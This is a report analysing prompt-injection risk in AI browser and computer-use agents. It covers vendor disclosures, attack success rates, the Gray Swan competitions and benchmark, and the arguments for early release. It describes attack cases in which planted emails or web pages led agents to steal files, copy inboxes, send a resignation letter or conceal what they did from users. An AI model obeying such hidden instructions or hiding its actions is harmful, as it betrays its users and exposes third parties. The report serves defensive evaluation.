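| File theft in chat, later in Cowork | 25 October 2025 | Closed as a model safety issue; reversed on 30 October | After the Cowork demonstration of 14 January 2026; exact date unpublished |
| Websites sending Claude instructions (Koi) | 26 December 2025 | Confirmed within 24 hours | 15 January 2026 |
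| Account takeover by email (Zenity Labs) | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Closed as informative and as a duplicate | None when Zenity Labs published |
| ClaudeBleed (LayerX) | 27 April 2026 | Closed as a duplicate | Partial, 6 May 2026 |
| Dispatch (Weizman) | 14 May 2026 | Valid, but closed as a duplicate | None by 4 November 2026; retirement planned |
| Faked clicks (Manifold) | 21 May 2026 | Closed as a duplicate | None by 14 July 2026 |

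Anthropic usually replied quickly but fixed the flaws completely much less often. The three reports from April and May 2026 all concerned extensions sending messages as the user through claude.ai.

Companies routinely label a report a "duplicate" when they already know about the problem, and the label doesn't mean that they have dismissed the report. It can leave researchers unable to follow the repair, because they cannot see the internal report that is supposed to cover it. The Hacker News noted that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that the company had accepted the remaining risk.

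How Anthropic classified reports may also have contributed to the delays. It first treated Rehberger's finding as a model safety issue, and Zenity's as information that did not require a fix. Both attacks began with prompt injection, which Anthropic had already said it could not fully prevent. A report of such an attack can look like another example of a known weakness, even when a later step in the attack has an ordinary fix. Rehberger's attack had such a step, as the check Anthropic added to Cowork shows.

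Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that could run an attacker's code when a developer had opened a malicious project but not yet agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing the project's settings. It publicly described these flaws and the Cowork error so that other developers could avoid them.

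Most of the critical accounts come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming findings. Forever Security's own account is the only evidence for the BragJack result for Claude. The evidence for the faked clicks is stronger because The Hacker News checked the code itself. Anthropic's side of these disputes is mostly limited to short replies that the researchers quoted.

Customers would also have had trouble learning about the flaws from official sources. Companies use CVEs, public identifiers for specific security flaws, to track what they need to patch. The Hacker News found no CVE for either of Manifold's findings and no advisory from Anthropic. The BragJack flaw in Claude had no CVE either, although those in Google's and Microsoft's products did. Anthropic published far more about the general failure rate of its models than about specific flaws in the products its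 customers used.

### Demonstrations and real victims

The published evidence is almost all from demonstrations. The Hacker News described BragJack as a set of researcher tests, not attacks seen in the wild, and wrote that Forever Security had reported no real attacks through Dispatch. PromptArmor, Zenity Labs and LayerX also described their own tests and identified no victims.

However, some of the attacks Anthropic uses in training come from monitoring real use, so attackers do target these products. Anthropic does not say how many of those attacks succeeded or whether anyone lost data or money.

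A successful hijack may leave little evidence. The agent works in the user's own browser and accounts, so a stolen file can look like one the user chose to share. In Zenity's demonstration, the victim received the summary they had asked for, and in LayerX's, the agent deleted the email it had sent. Anthropic warns that when hostile content makes an agent send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call".

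Even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether anyone used the Cowork flaw before the fix. The stolen files went to Anthropic's own servers, but the company says that requests from Cowork look like any other customer's there.

The lack of known victims is still some evidence against very large-scale theft, since many people losing accounts or money would probably have noticed and complained. It is much weaker evidence that no attacker copied a few valuable files from a few chosen people.

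## What do other AI companies disclose about the same weakness?

OpenAI published a failure rate for a browser agent three months before Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome. The agent, Operator, was a research preview released in January 2025 that used its own browser. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model that May, it reported that the new model's susceptibility to prompt injection was 20%, compared with 23% for the previous model (OpenAI, 2025).

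The 20% rate is for the model alone. OpenAI's main defence was a separate monitor that checked the screen and paused the agent if anything looked suspicious. The company gave no new rate with the monitor running. It said it had reused the test from the previous model and referred readers to the original Operator system card for details.

OpenAI also limited Operator by training it to refuse banking transactions and requiring users to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. In tests, Operator asked for confirmation 94% of the time before actions such as sending an email, and every time before a financial transaction. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent also had a terminal with limited network access and connectors to sources such as Google Drive, so a hijacked agent could reach more data.

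### OpenAI's Atlas browser

With Atlas, OpenAI moved the agent into the browser where users do their own work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Most of the post describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses before criminals do. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker can revise the text and try again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

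In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI said its attacker had also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new model against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

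OpenAI reported in the post that it had found serious attacks and trained against them, but it gave no attack success rate from before or after this update. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it did not need, check confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions.

### Google's agent in Chrome

Google described its defences two weeks earlier, while Chrome's agent features were still in preview. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) called prompt injection the main new threat to all browsers with agent features and an "open challenge". Parker said the model that plans the agent's steps is "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read web pages.

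Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Google also designed Chrome to restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. At first, Google implemented only the second list. The agent asks the user for confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites, and tries to ask before it makes a payment or sends a message.

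Google measures how often attacks succeed and uses the results to check every engineering change, but Parker gave no figures. Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries.

From a description of the design, unlike a success rate, customers can learn which protections hold even when the agent obeys an attacker. One example is a browser that prevents the agent from acting on unrelated sites. But customers still can't tell how often attacks succeed on the sites the agent is allowed to use. Google Cloud assures its business customers that when someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". The design can't guarantee this, because the critic, like Anthropic's classifier, may miss a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

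### Why the spring 2026 figures cannot be ranked

VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the end of May 2026. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on tool use, programming, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, from a test of known attacks through connectors. Google said that Gemini 3 resisted attacks better but gave no number, and the red-teaming in its separate safety report did not cover prompt injection.

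Meta had no system card for a closed model, one that only its developer can run. But it had tested its protective software on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

If the robustness score is the share of attacks that failed, GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 means that about 3.7% succeeded. Anthropic reported browser attack success rates for Opus 4.8 of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. GPT-5.5's rate would then be less than an eighth of Opus 4.8's rate without safeguards but about seven times its rate with them, so which model looks safer depends on which of Anthropic's figures a buyer uses.

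Anthropic's results can't be validly compared with OpenAI's or Meta's. OpenAI replayed known attacks through connectors, while Anthropic used attacks that professional red-teamers had developed for web pages. Meta measured how much its protective software helps, not how well a particular model resists attacks.

Scores from the same company on the same test are easier to interpret. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998, so the failure rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI did not present this as a setback, whereas Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 had become worse at resisting attacks in programming.

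### What companies added later in 2026

OpenAI published much more from July onwards. *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger automated attacker, which OpenAI trained alongside its target models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the target models earned one for resisting an attack while still completing their task. As the target models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and keeps the attacker private.

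OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

The announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user. That figure does not cover instructions hidden in web pages or emails, which OpenAI calls "indirect" attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI added results for these attacks to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August. Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as direct ones.

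OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI dropped the connector test behind the 0.963 score because recent models did too well on it.

The card includes a related test that OpenAI did not count as prompt injection. While doing a browsing task, the agent could reach a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Sol's failure rate was 0.05%, 3.77% or 52%, depending on who gave the hostile instructions and how hard OpenAI had tried to make it fail.

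A newer company, Reflection AI, published its own attack success rates when it released its first model, Beam, in November. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 3.1% and 3.6% on two tests. Adding a short instruction to treat outside content as data reduced these to 0.3% and zero. Reflection AI warned that it had used one fixed attack template, and that the results did not show how Beam would do against attackers who adapt.

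Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few prompt injection attempts succeeded, but Reflection AI acknowledged that a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. A customer who saw only the 0.3% figure would have a much better impression of the model.

| Release | What the company said about the problem | Rate published | Test method | Limits on release |
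|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator, May 2025 update | A risk that needs several defences | 20% for the model alone | Left to the earlier system card | Research preview |
| Google's agent in Chrome, December 2025 | An open challenge | None | Described in outline | Preview |
| OpenAI Atlas, December 2025 update | Unlikely ever to be fully solved | None | Automated attacker described in detail | None described |
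| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Most robust OpenAI model so far | 0.21% on OpenAI's own test | Automated attacker and an outside benchmark | Broad release |
| Reflection AI Beam, November 2026 | A risk for any agent that reads outside content | 3.1% and 3.6%; 0.3% and 0% with the added instruction | Described in detail, including the added instruction | None; anyone can download it |

### The Gray Swan competition

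The nearest thing to a common test is a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, considers such competitions a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attacks. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write up the results, so the findings do not depend on one developer's account.

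*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, programming and computer use. Participants controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking.

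In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user. For example, when a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, without revealing that anything went wrong.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with overall success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Gemini in all 37. The success rates exclude attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but did not conceal it well enough. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate.

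Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether successful attacks carried over to other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, which was much easier to attack, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the most resistant model is therefore likely to threaten products from several companies.

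Human red-teamers may have missed some weaknesses. OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's scenarios and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, one of the original targets. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the earlier study by Nasr and colleagues, people had beaten the automated search.

### The benchmark built on it

Gray Swan and its partners turned a later round of the competition into a benchmark that developers can run on new models. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic published results for its own models and its competitors' in the July 2026 system card for Opus 5. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

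| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than 15 against Opus 5.

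Anthropic had an interest in these results, since it helped build the benchmark, published the comparison and came first. But the conditions did not clearly favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had them. It also warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, because the attacks came from a round in which that model had been a target.

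OpenAI's own results support Anthropic's figure for Sol. In September, OpenAI used a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks from two rounds, and reported an attack success rate of 27.0% for Sol within 15 attempts, worse than the 20.0% Anthropic had published. The new GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 8.5% with safeguards enabled. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of attacks and different safeguard settings.

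The GPT-5.6 results also show why an outside test is valuable. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, Luna did best of the three models, at 2.94%, and Sol did worst. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol did best and Luna did worst, so a customer choosing among the models would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

Like other benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks, this one can become outdated. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the companies whose models they beat, which helps those companies improve but may also inflate later scores. It tries to keep the test current by repeating the competition, and had held six rounds by August 2026. In November Reflection AI said it was co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty against working agent products. Testing those products should be more informative for customers than testing models without their usual safeguards.

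### Does publishing a bad number pay?

Publishing a failure rate can bring a company bad publicity. In November 2025, The Decoder wrote in a headline that Opus 4.5 "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". It acknowledged in the article that Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors, whose failure rates reached 92%, but the headline was about the company that had published the results.

Eight months later, the same site, The Decoder, ran a headline saying that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem in the browser, based on the zero in Anthropic's system card. VentureBeat gave Anthropic credit even for a bad result, calling the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 "the one solid piece of ground" in its comparison because the other developers had published nothing comparable. Anthropic makes use of its lead, noting in the Opus 5 card that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol.

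Disclosure can therefore be both honest and good marketing, but companies may publish only the results that make them look good. OpenAI gave no rate for Atlas in December 2025 but published several for GPT-6 Astra, which did well. Anthropic launched Cowork without publishing a rate. But both companies have also published unfavorable results, including Anthropic's 11.2% for Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's fall from 0.998 to 0.963. Reflection AI published a table in which five competing models resisted attacks better than its own model, Beam.

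A company loses little by not publishing its rates while most of its competitors don't publish theirs, because buyers have nothing to compare. VentureBeat recommended that buyers treat any surface without a published rate as untested. If enough large customers did so, companies that withheld their rates would start to lose sales.

Comparisons may already be prompting companies to disclose more. Anthropic published Sol's result on the Gray Swan benchmark in July, and by early September OpenAI had begun reporting the same kind of result itself. OpenAI had helped with the original competition and may have planned to do this anyway, so the timing is only suggestive. Google's December 2025 post shows that a company can routinely measure its attack success rate and still keep it private.

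A company can also look open more easily when its competitors disclose little. Anthropic gave buyers far more information than Google did in spring 2026, but doing better than Google is a low standard for a product that can read someone's email. A stricter standard would be to tell customers what they need to know: how often skilled attackers succeed against the product as sold, and which reported flaws remain unfixed. In August 2026, Anthropic came close to meeting the first part of that standard for the Chrome extension, but not the second.

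## What is gained by releasing an agent before the problem is solved?

Anthropic has defended early release on three grounds: safety work should start while models are weak, developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from laboratory tests, and a useful agent is worth some risk if the possible damage is limited. None of these depends on the claim that rivals would release such agents anyway.

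### Starting while models are weak

Anthropic made the first argument for early release in October 2024, when it introduced computer use, which lets a model control a computer. It said it was "likely better" to introduce the ability early and start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Anthropic assigns models to AI Safety Levels according to the catastrophic harm they might cause, and higher levels require stronger protections. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at level 2 even with computer use, but Anthropic expected later models to need the protections of level 3 or 4. If one of those were the first to have computer use, Anthropic would meet the new safety problems in a far more dangerous model.

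Learning from early releases works only if lessons from a weak model still help with a strong one, and the evidence for that is mixed. Auto mode, which Anthropic built after two years of work on agents, stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in the browser test, which suggests that work on safeguards carries over. But without safeguards, Mythos 5 was much easier to hijack than its predecessor, so the model's own resistance did not carry over.

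"Stakes" also has a narrow meaning here. The safety levels concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, not what a hijacked agent can do to its own user. Losing a mailbox is just as bad for its owner whether the model is level 2 or level 3. Within days of the 2024 release, a researcher took over a computer through a level 2 Claude model. The argument therefore has little bearing on theft and sabotage, the most common threats from prompt injection.

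The low-stakes period has ended, even in Anthropic's sense. In July 2026 Anthropic applied level 3 protections to Opus 5, as it had to Opus 4.8. It treats Opus 5 as potentially able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and described their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of a misaligned model causing catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Customers can use Fable models in the browser extension that began as a trial for 1,000 people.

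Anyone can subscribe to Fable, so an attacker does not need a hijack to use these abilities. Anthropic designed its filters to block dangerous biology and hacking requests from anyone, including hijackers. A hijack does give the attacker the victim's access to accounts and files, and a more capable agent can do more with that access. The 2024 model completed only 14.9% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, so an attacker could not have relied on it to finish a long theft.

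People also give stronger agents more access. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By 2026 its developers routinely gave Claude that much access. Anthropic said that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do "only grows".

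The 2024 argument is a good reason to start early, but it cannot justify releasing today's models on the same terms. Anthropic has partly recognised this. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the possible damage too great. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology are strong enough to offer Fable 5.2, a newer model, to all users. Those safeguards restrict what a user can get the model to do, but a model that has them can still fail to protect the user from a stranger's hidden instructions.

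### What a small pilot could teach

When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it said internal testing could not replicate real browsing, SiliconANGLE reported. The company planned to use what it learned to refine its safety systems and develop better permission controls, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome in limited beta*.

This is plausible, because the people who design a test choose its tasks, websites and attacks. A pilot shows what users actually ask for and how they react when the agent asks for permission. In principle, it also shows how often agents encounter hostile text, which attack success rates don't measure.

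A small pilot is badly suited to studying real attacks. Suppose 1,000 users each have an agent that reads 100 pages a day, and one page in a million carries an attack. In three weeks, the agents would read 2.1 million pages and encounter about two attacks. If one page in 10,000 carried an attack, they would encounter about 210. Attackers also have little reason to write attacks for a product that only 1,000 people use. A trial may therefore have to put many people at risk before it catches many real attacks.

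Anthropic has published little about what it learned from the Chrome pilot. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it attributed its progress to training on simulated web content, better classifiers and expert red-teaming. It mentioned no attack or lesson that came from the pilot's users. The library of attacks it described in August 2026 draws partly on "real-world monitoring", but Anthropic did not say how much the monitoring contributed or whether it included the pilot. Anthropic also said the pilot had let it test the extension "while also shoring up our defenses", but it could have strengthened those defenses without learning of any attacks from the pilot.

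Anthropic has reasons to keep some of this private, since details could expose users' browsing or help attackers. But publishing how many real attacks it detected, and how many succeeded, would do neither. Learning was the stated reason for exposing those customers to an 11.2% attack success rate, so the lack of these figures considerably weakens the argument for releasing early.

Claude Code, the programming agent, provides better evidence. Anthropic found from usage data that people approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A collection of test attacks would not have revealed this. Anthropic responded with a sandbox that cut the number of requests by 84%, and later with auto mode, whose mechanism now also checks Claude's actions in Chrome. So releasing one agent did lead to a safeguard for another. However, Anthropic learned about users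 rather than attackers, and the problem appeared within weeks, so a short trial would probably have revealed it.

Release also let outside researchers examine the products, and they found serious flaws in Cowork and the Chrome extension. But they demonstrated these flaws in their own tests, without needing ordinary customers to use the products, so Anthropic could have paid them to attack the software before it went on sale. A report also doesn't help much if the company fails to act on it in time. Anthropic released Cowork with a file-theft flaw that Rehberger had reported in the chat product eleven weeks earlier.

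### Learning without exposing customers

Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic sponsored a large test that put no customers at risk, because the agents' tools were simulated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the test, a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also sponsored. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased, both by talking to the agents and by hiding instructions in data.

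Competitions of this kind produce many attacks cheaply. In the later one, run by Dziemian and colleagues, the prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, excluding organising costs. They picked 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark and gave each participating developer all the attack data for its own models, to help it make them more resistant. The competition's attackers were skilled, and they supplied far more material than the 1,000 users in the example above would, even if the web were hostile enough for those users to meet 210 attacks in three weeks.

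Live contests can also show where a particular model is weak. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on a bug bounty in which experts attacked several models in 11 scenarios without knowing which model they were attacking. Each expert could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so nobody could raise the count by repeating an attack that worked. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against the new Sonnet 5 and 1.41% of the time against Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was weakest at programming, where 3.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.1% for Sonnet 5.

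These contests have limits that support part of Anthropic's case for a pilot. The organisers choose the scenarios, so participants cannot reveal a risk in a task nobody thought to include. The June contest also tested Claude models without the protections in Anthropic's products, so it could not have exposed a faulty browser extension, such as the one that accepted faked clicks. Gray Swan's newer bounty removes the second limit by targeting working agent products, but it came more than a year after the Chrome pilot began. Reflection AI, one of the bounty's sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

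A company can start learning about everyday use from its own staff. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave early versions to employees and selected outside users, collected their comments and monitored internal use for bad behaviour. Employees understand the risks better than most customers, and the company itself is harmed if someone hijacks their work accounts. Employees are not typical users, but the Chrome pilot also began with an atypical group of 1,000 people, who paid at least $100 a month for Claude.

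A pilot with customers is most useful for learning how ordinary people use an agent. Paid experts and competitions find attacks faster and create no victims.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Anthropic now justifies release more by how useful agents are than by what can be learned from releasing them. As agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, Anthropic argues, people lose more by not using them, until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption, as long as products can be made safe". The task for engineers is then to limit the damage a failure can do.

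A browser agent can use systems that other agents can't reach. Anthropic points out that many internal dashboards, old business systems and supplier websites have no connector for Claude. Claude's browser extension can use them with the user's existing logins, which saves people a lot of copying and clicking.

But the logins that make the agent useful also make it dangerous. Anthropic advises against using the extension even on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out almost any mailbox, yet Anthropic promoted the extension in 2025 partly for drafting email replies. Users who follow the advice lose much of the benefit, and those who ignore it take more risk than Anthropic recommends. Any comparison of benefits and risks therefore has to measure both on the same tasks.

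The possible damage is also harder to limit in a browser. Anthropic's account of containment covers its chat product, Claude Code and Cowork, where it can isolate the code that Claude runs, but it does not cover the Chrome extension. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the victim asked only for a summary, but one malicious email gave access to their inbox, Google Drive, Slack and X accounts because the browser could reach them.

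Some of the losses also fall on people who get none of the benefit. A stolen mailbox contains messages from colleagues, relatives and clients who never agreed to let an AI agent read them. A user can decide that saving an hour a week is worth a small risk to their own data, but that does not settle whether the risk to other people is acceptable.

### How low does the rate have to be?

On the day Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, Willison called the 11.2% rate "a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents could be a good idea without "100% reliable protection". He said he disliked discouraging a technology that so many people wanted, but the approach still seemed "doomed to failure" to him. The permission settings did not change his mind, because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

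VentureBeat reported that Anthropic executives acknowledged 11.2% was too high for widespread deployment. The executives and Willison disagreed about whether a small trial was acceptable at that rate, and whether any rate above zero could ever be low enough.

Requiring complete reliability would rule out many things people sensibly use. Companies give employees email accounts even though criminals trick employees with phishing emails every day. People use browsers even though attackers sometimes exploit security bugs in them before anyone fixes the bugs. In both cases, people accept some failures because they would otherwise have to do without something valuable.

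After an internal exercise in which Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs, Anthropic wrote that a human contractor with the same instructions "would have done the same thing", but gave no test result to support this. The instructions also came from the user, whom a contractor would normally obey. A person asked to answer some emails would be much less likely to forward a company's confidential messages because a stranger's email said to. A proper comparison would give people and agents the same inboxes and attacks, then count how often each did what the attacker wanted.

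Human failures also spread less easily than an agent's. A trick that works on one human assistant may fail on the next, but a million people may be using the same model, and an attack that works on it once has a good chance of working against other users. But a developer can protect all those users at once by retraining the model, while no company can retrain its whole staff at once.

Ordinary software is a closer comparison, but it supports Willison more than it first appears to. Users tolerate unknown bugs in a browser because its developer will fix them when someone finds them. They would be much less tolerant of a browser whose developer knew that one in nine attacks of a certain type worked but had no complete fix.

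How low the rate needs to be depends on how many attacks a person will face:

highest acceptable rate = hijacks the user would accept per year ÷ attacks encountered per year

Suppose again that a user's agent reads 100 pages a day and that one in 10,000 is hostile. The agent then encounters 3.65 attacks a year. If the user would accept one hijack per century, the highest acceptable attack success rate is 0.01 ÷ 3.65, or about 0.27%. Someone who faces one attack a week would need a rate below about 0.02% for the same protection. As the number of attacks grows, the acceptable rate approaches zero. This is why a security specialist who has a persistent attacker in mind asks for a defense that stops 100% of attacks, while a product manager thinking of the average customer does not.

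On these assumptions, Willison was right that 11.2% was far too high for an agent in someone's everyday browser. The August 2026 rates of zero to 0.3%, measured against expert attacks with all safeguards on, are roughly low enough for a user whom nobody is targeting, but may not be for someone likely to be targeted, such as a company's finance director. The calculation also treats all hijacks as equally bad, although even one per century would outweigh the agent's benefits if it emptied a pension account.

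Willison's standard of complete reliability is too strict as a rule for every agent and every task. It is reasonable for losses that a user could not recover from, and a developer can sometimes meet it without solving prompt injection. For example, an agent that has no access to a bank account cannot empty it, even if a prompt injection succeeds. A small chance of failure is tolerable when the loss would be a wasted afternoon or a badly worded draft.

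### What a limited rollout limits

Releasing an agent to only 1,000 people limits how many users' agents an attacker can hijack at once. It also gives criminals less reason to develop attacks and makes the product easier to withdraw if something goes badly wrong. A small release reduces total harm more reliably than it reduces other kinds of harm.

Keeping a trial small does not protect the individual participant, who has the same inbox to lose whether there are 1,000 users or a million. The first users of Claude for Chrome also had weaker safeguards than those who joined after November. People who pay $100 or $200 a month for Claude may use it for professional work, which could make their accounts worth more to a thief than the average customer's. The people who write to participants are exposed too.

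The limit is also temporary. TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* reported that Anthropic opened the extension to Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers after several months of testing with Max subscribers. A pilot's long-term protection therefore depends on what has to improve before the pilot ends.

Anthropic promised lower attack success rates before a wider release but did not say how low they had to be. It expanded the release in November with a best rate of 1.4%, although it called even 1% a meaningful risk. The improvement was large, and the decision may have been reasonable. If Anthropic had set a threshold and chosen a test in advance, outsiders could have checked whether the extension met the threshold.

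## Can warnings and approval prompts shift the risk to users?

Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome or Cowork that they "remain responsible" for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends, the purchases it makes and the scheduled tasks it runs while they are away. Holding users responsible is fair when they give a careless instruction. It is harder to justify when a stranger's hidden text caused the action, because the user did not choose the action and may not know about it.

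The best argument for leaving this risk with users is that they agreed to it. In medicine, a patient's agreement counts only if the patient understands the risks and is free to refuse. The same should hold for users of AI agents. Anthropic also relies on users to watch for attacks and approve actions, so they would need to recognise an attack in time to stop it.

### Do users understand the risk?

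Anthropic explains the danger in plain language. Its safety page for the Chrome extension describes a to-do list with invisible instructions for Claude to copy the user's bank statements into a shared document. On the Cowork page, Anthropic explains that the damage depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and is allowed to do. Users control much of both, so they can act on this warning. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) credited the company for honest warnings, because no filter is guaranteed to stop every future attack.

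Users can't work out their own risk from Anthropic's pages on the extension and Cowork. Anthropic's rate for the extension, below 0.08%, is for Opus 4.8, and many customers now use newer models. The Cowork page gives no rate, only a "non-zero" chance of an attack, which could mean anything from one hijack a month to one in a thousand years. Neither page includes an estimate of how often users encounter attacks.

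The Chrome page also fails to warn users that other browser extensions can give Claude orders in their name, although outsiders had shown by July 2026 that this was possible. The page does warn about hostile websites, emails and documents, but users cannot consent to the extension risk if they have not heard of it.

For organisations that handle health records under the US privacy law HIPAA, Anthropic goes beyond a warning and turns the extension off by default. An administrator can turn it on, but Anthropic's contract for health data does not cover it. People who open their own medical records at home are only advised not to use Claude with them.

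### Can users notice an attack?

Anthropic tells Chrome users to stop a task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Users who follow this advice would catch a clumsy attack, but a careful attacker avoids such signs. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the victim received the email summary they had asked for while the attacker copied the inbox.

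When Anthropic released Cowork, it advised users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of ordinary people who do not program. They would have to know which actions a task normally requires to recognize a suspicious one.

Anthropic still gave this advice in late 2026, although it concedes much of Willison's point on the same page. It tells users not to expect to check every command, and warns that Claude could act on malicious instructions "before you notice". Scheduled tasks may run with nobody watching. Anthropic recommends keeping sensitive files and purchases out of such tasks and reviewing the results afterwards, though a review that reveals a theft cannot recover the data.

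Even people who understand the danger take risks. Willison has warned about prompt injection for years, yet he admitted that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks off, and that a malicious injection could then "cause havoc". If an expert trades safety for convenience, most customers probably will too.

### What the 93% approval rate shows

Approval prompts pause the software before it acts, which should make the user's job easier. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

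Most approval requests are for routine commands. If 97 out of 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The approval rate for dangerous requests is a much better measure of how carefully people review them.

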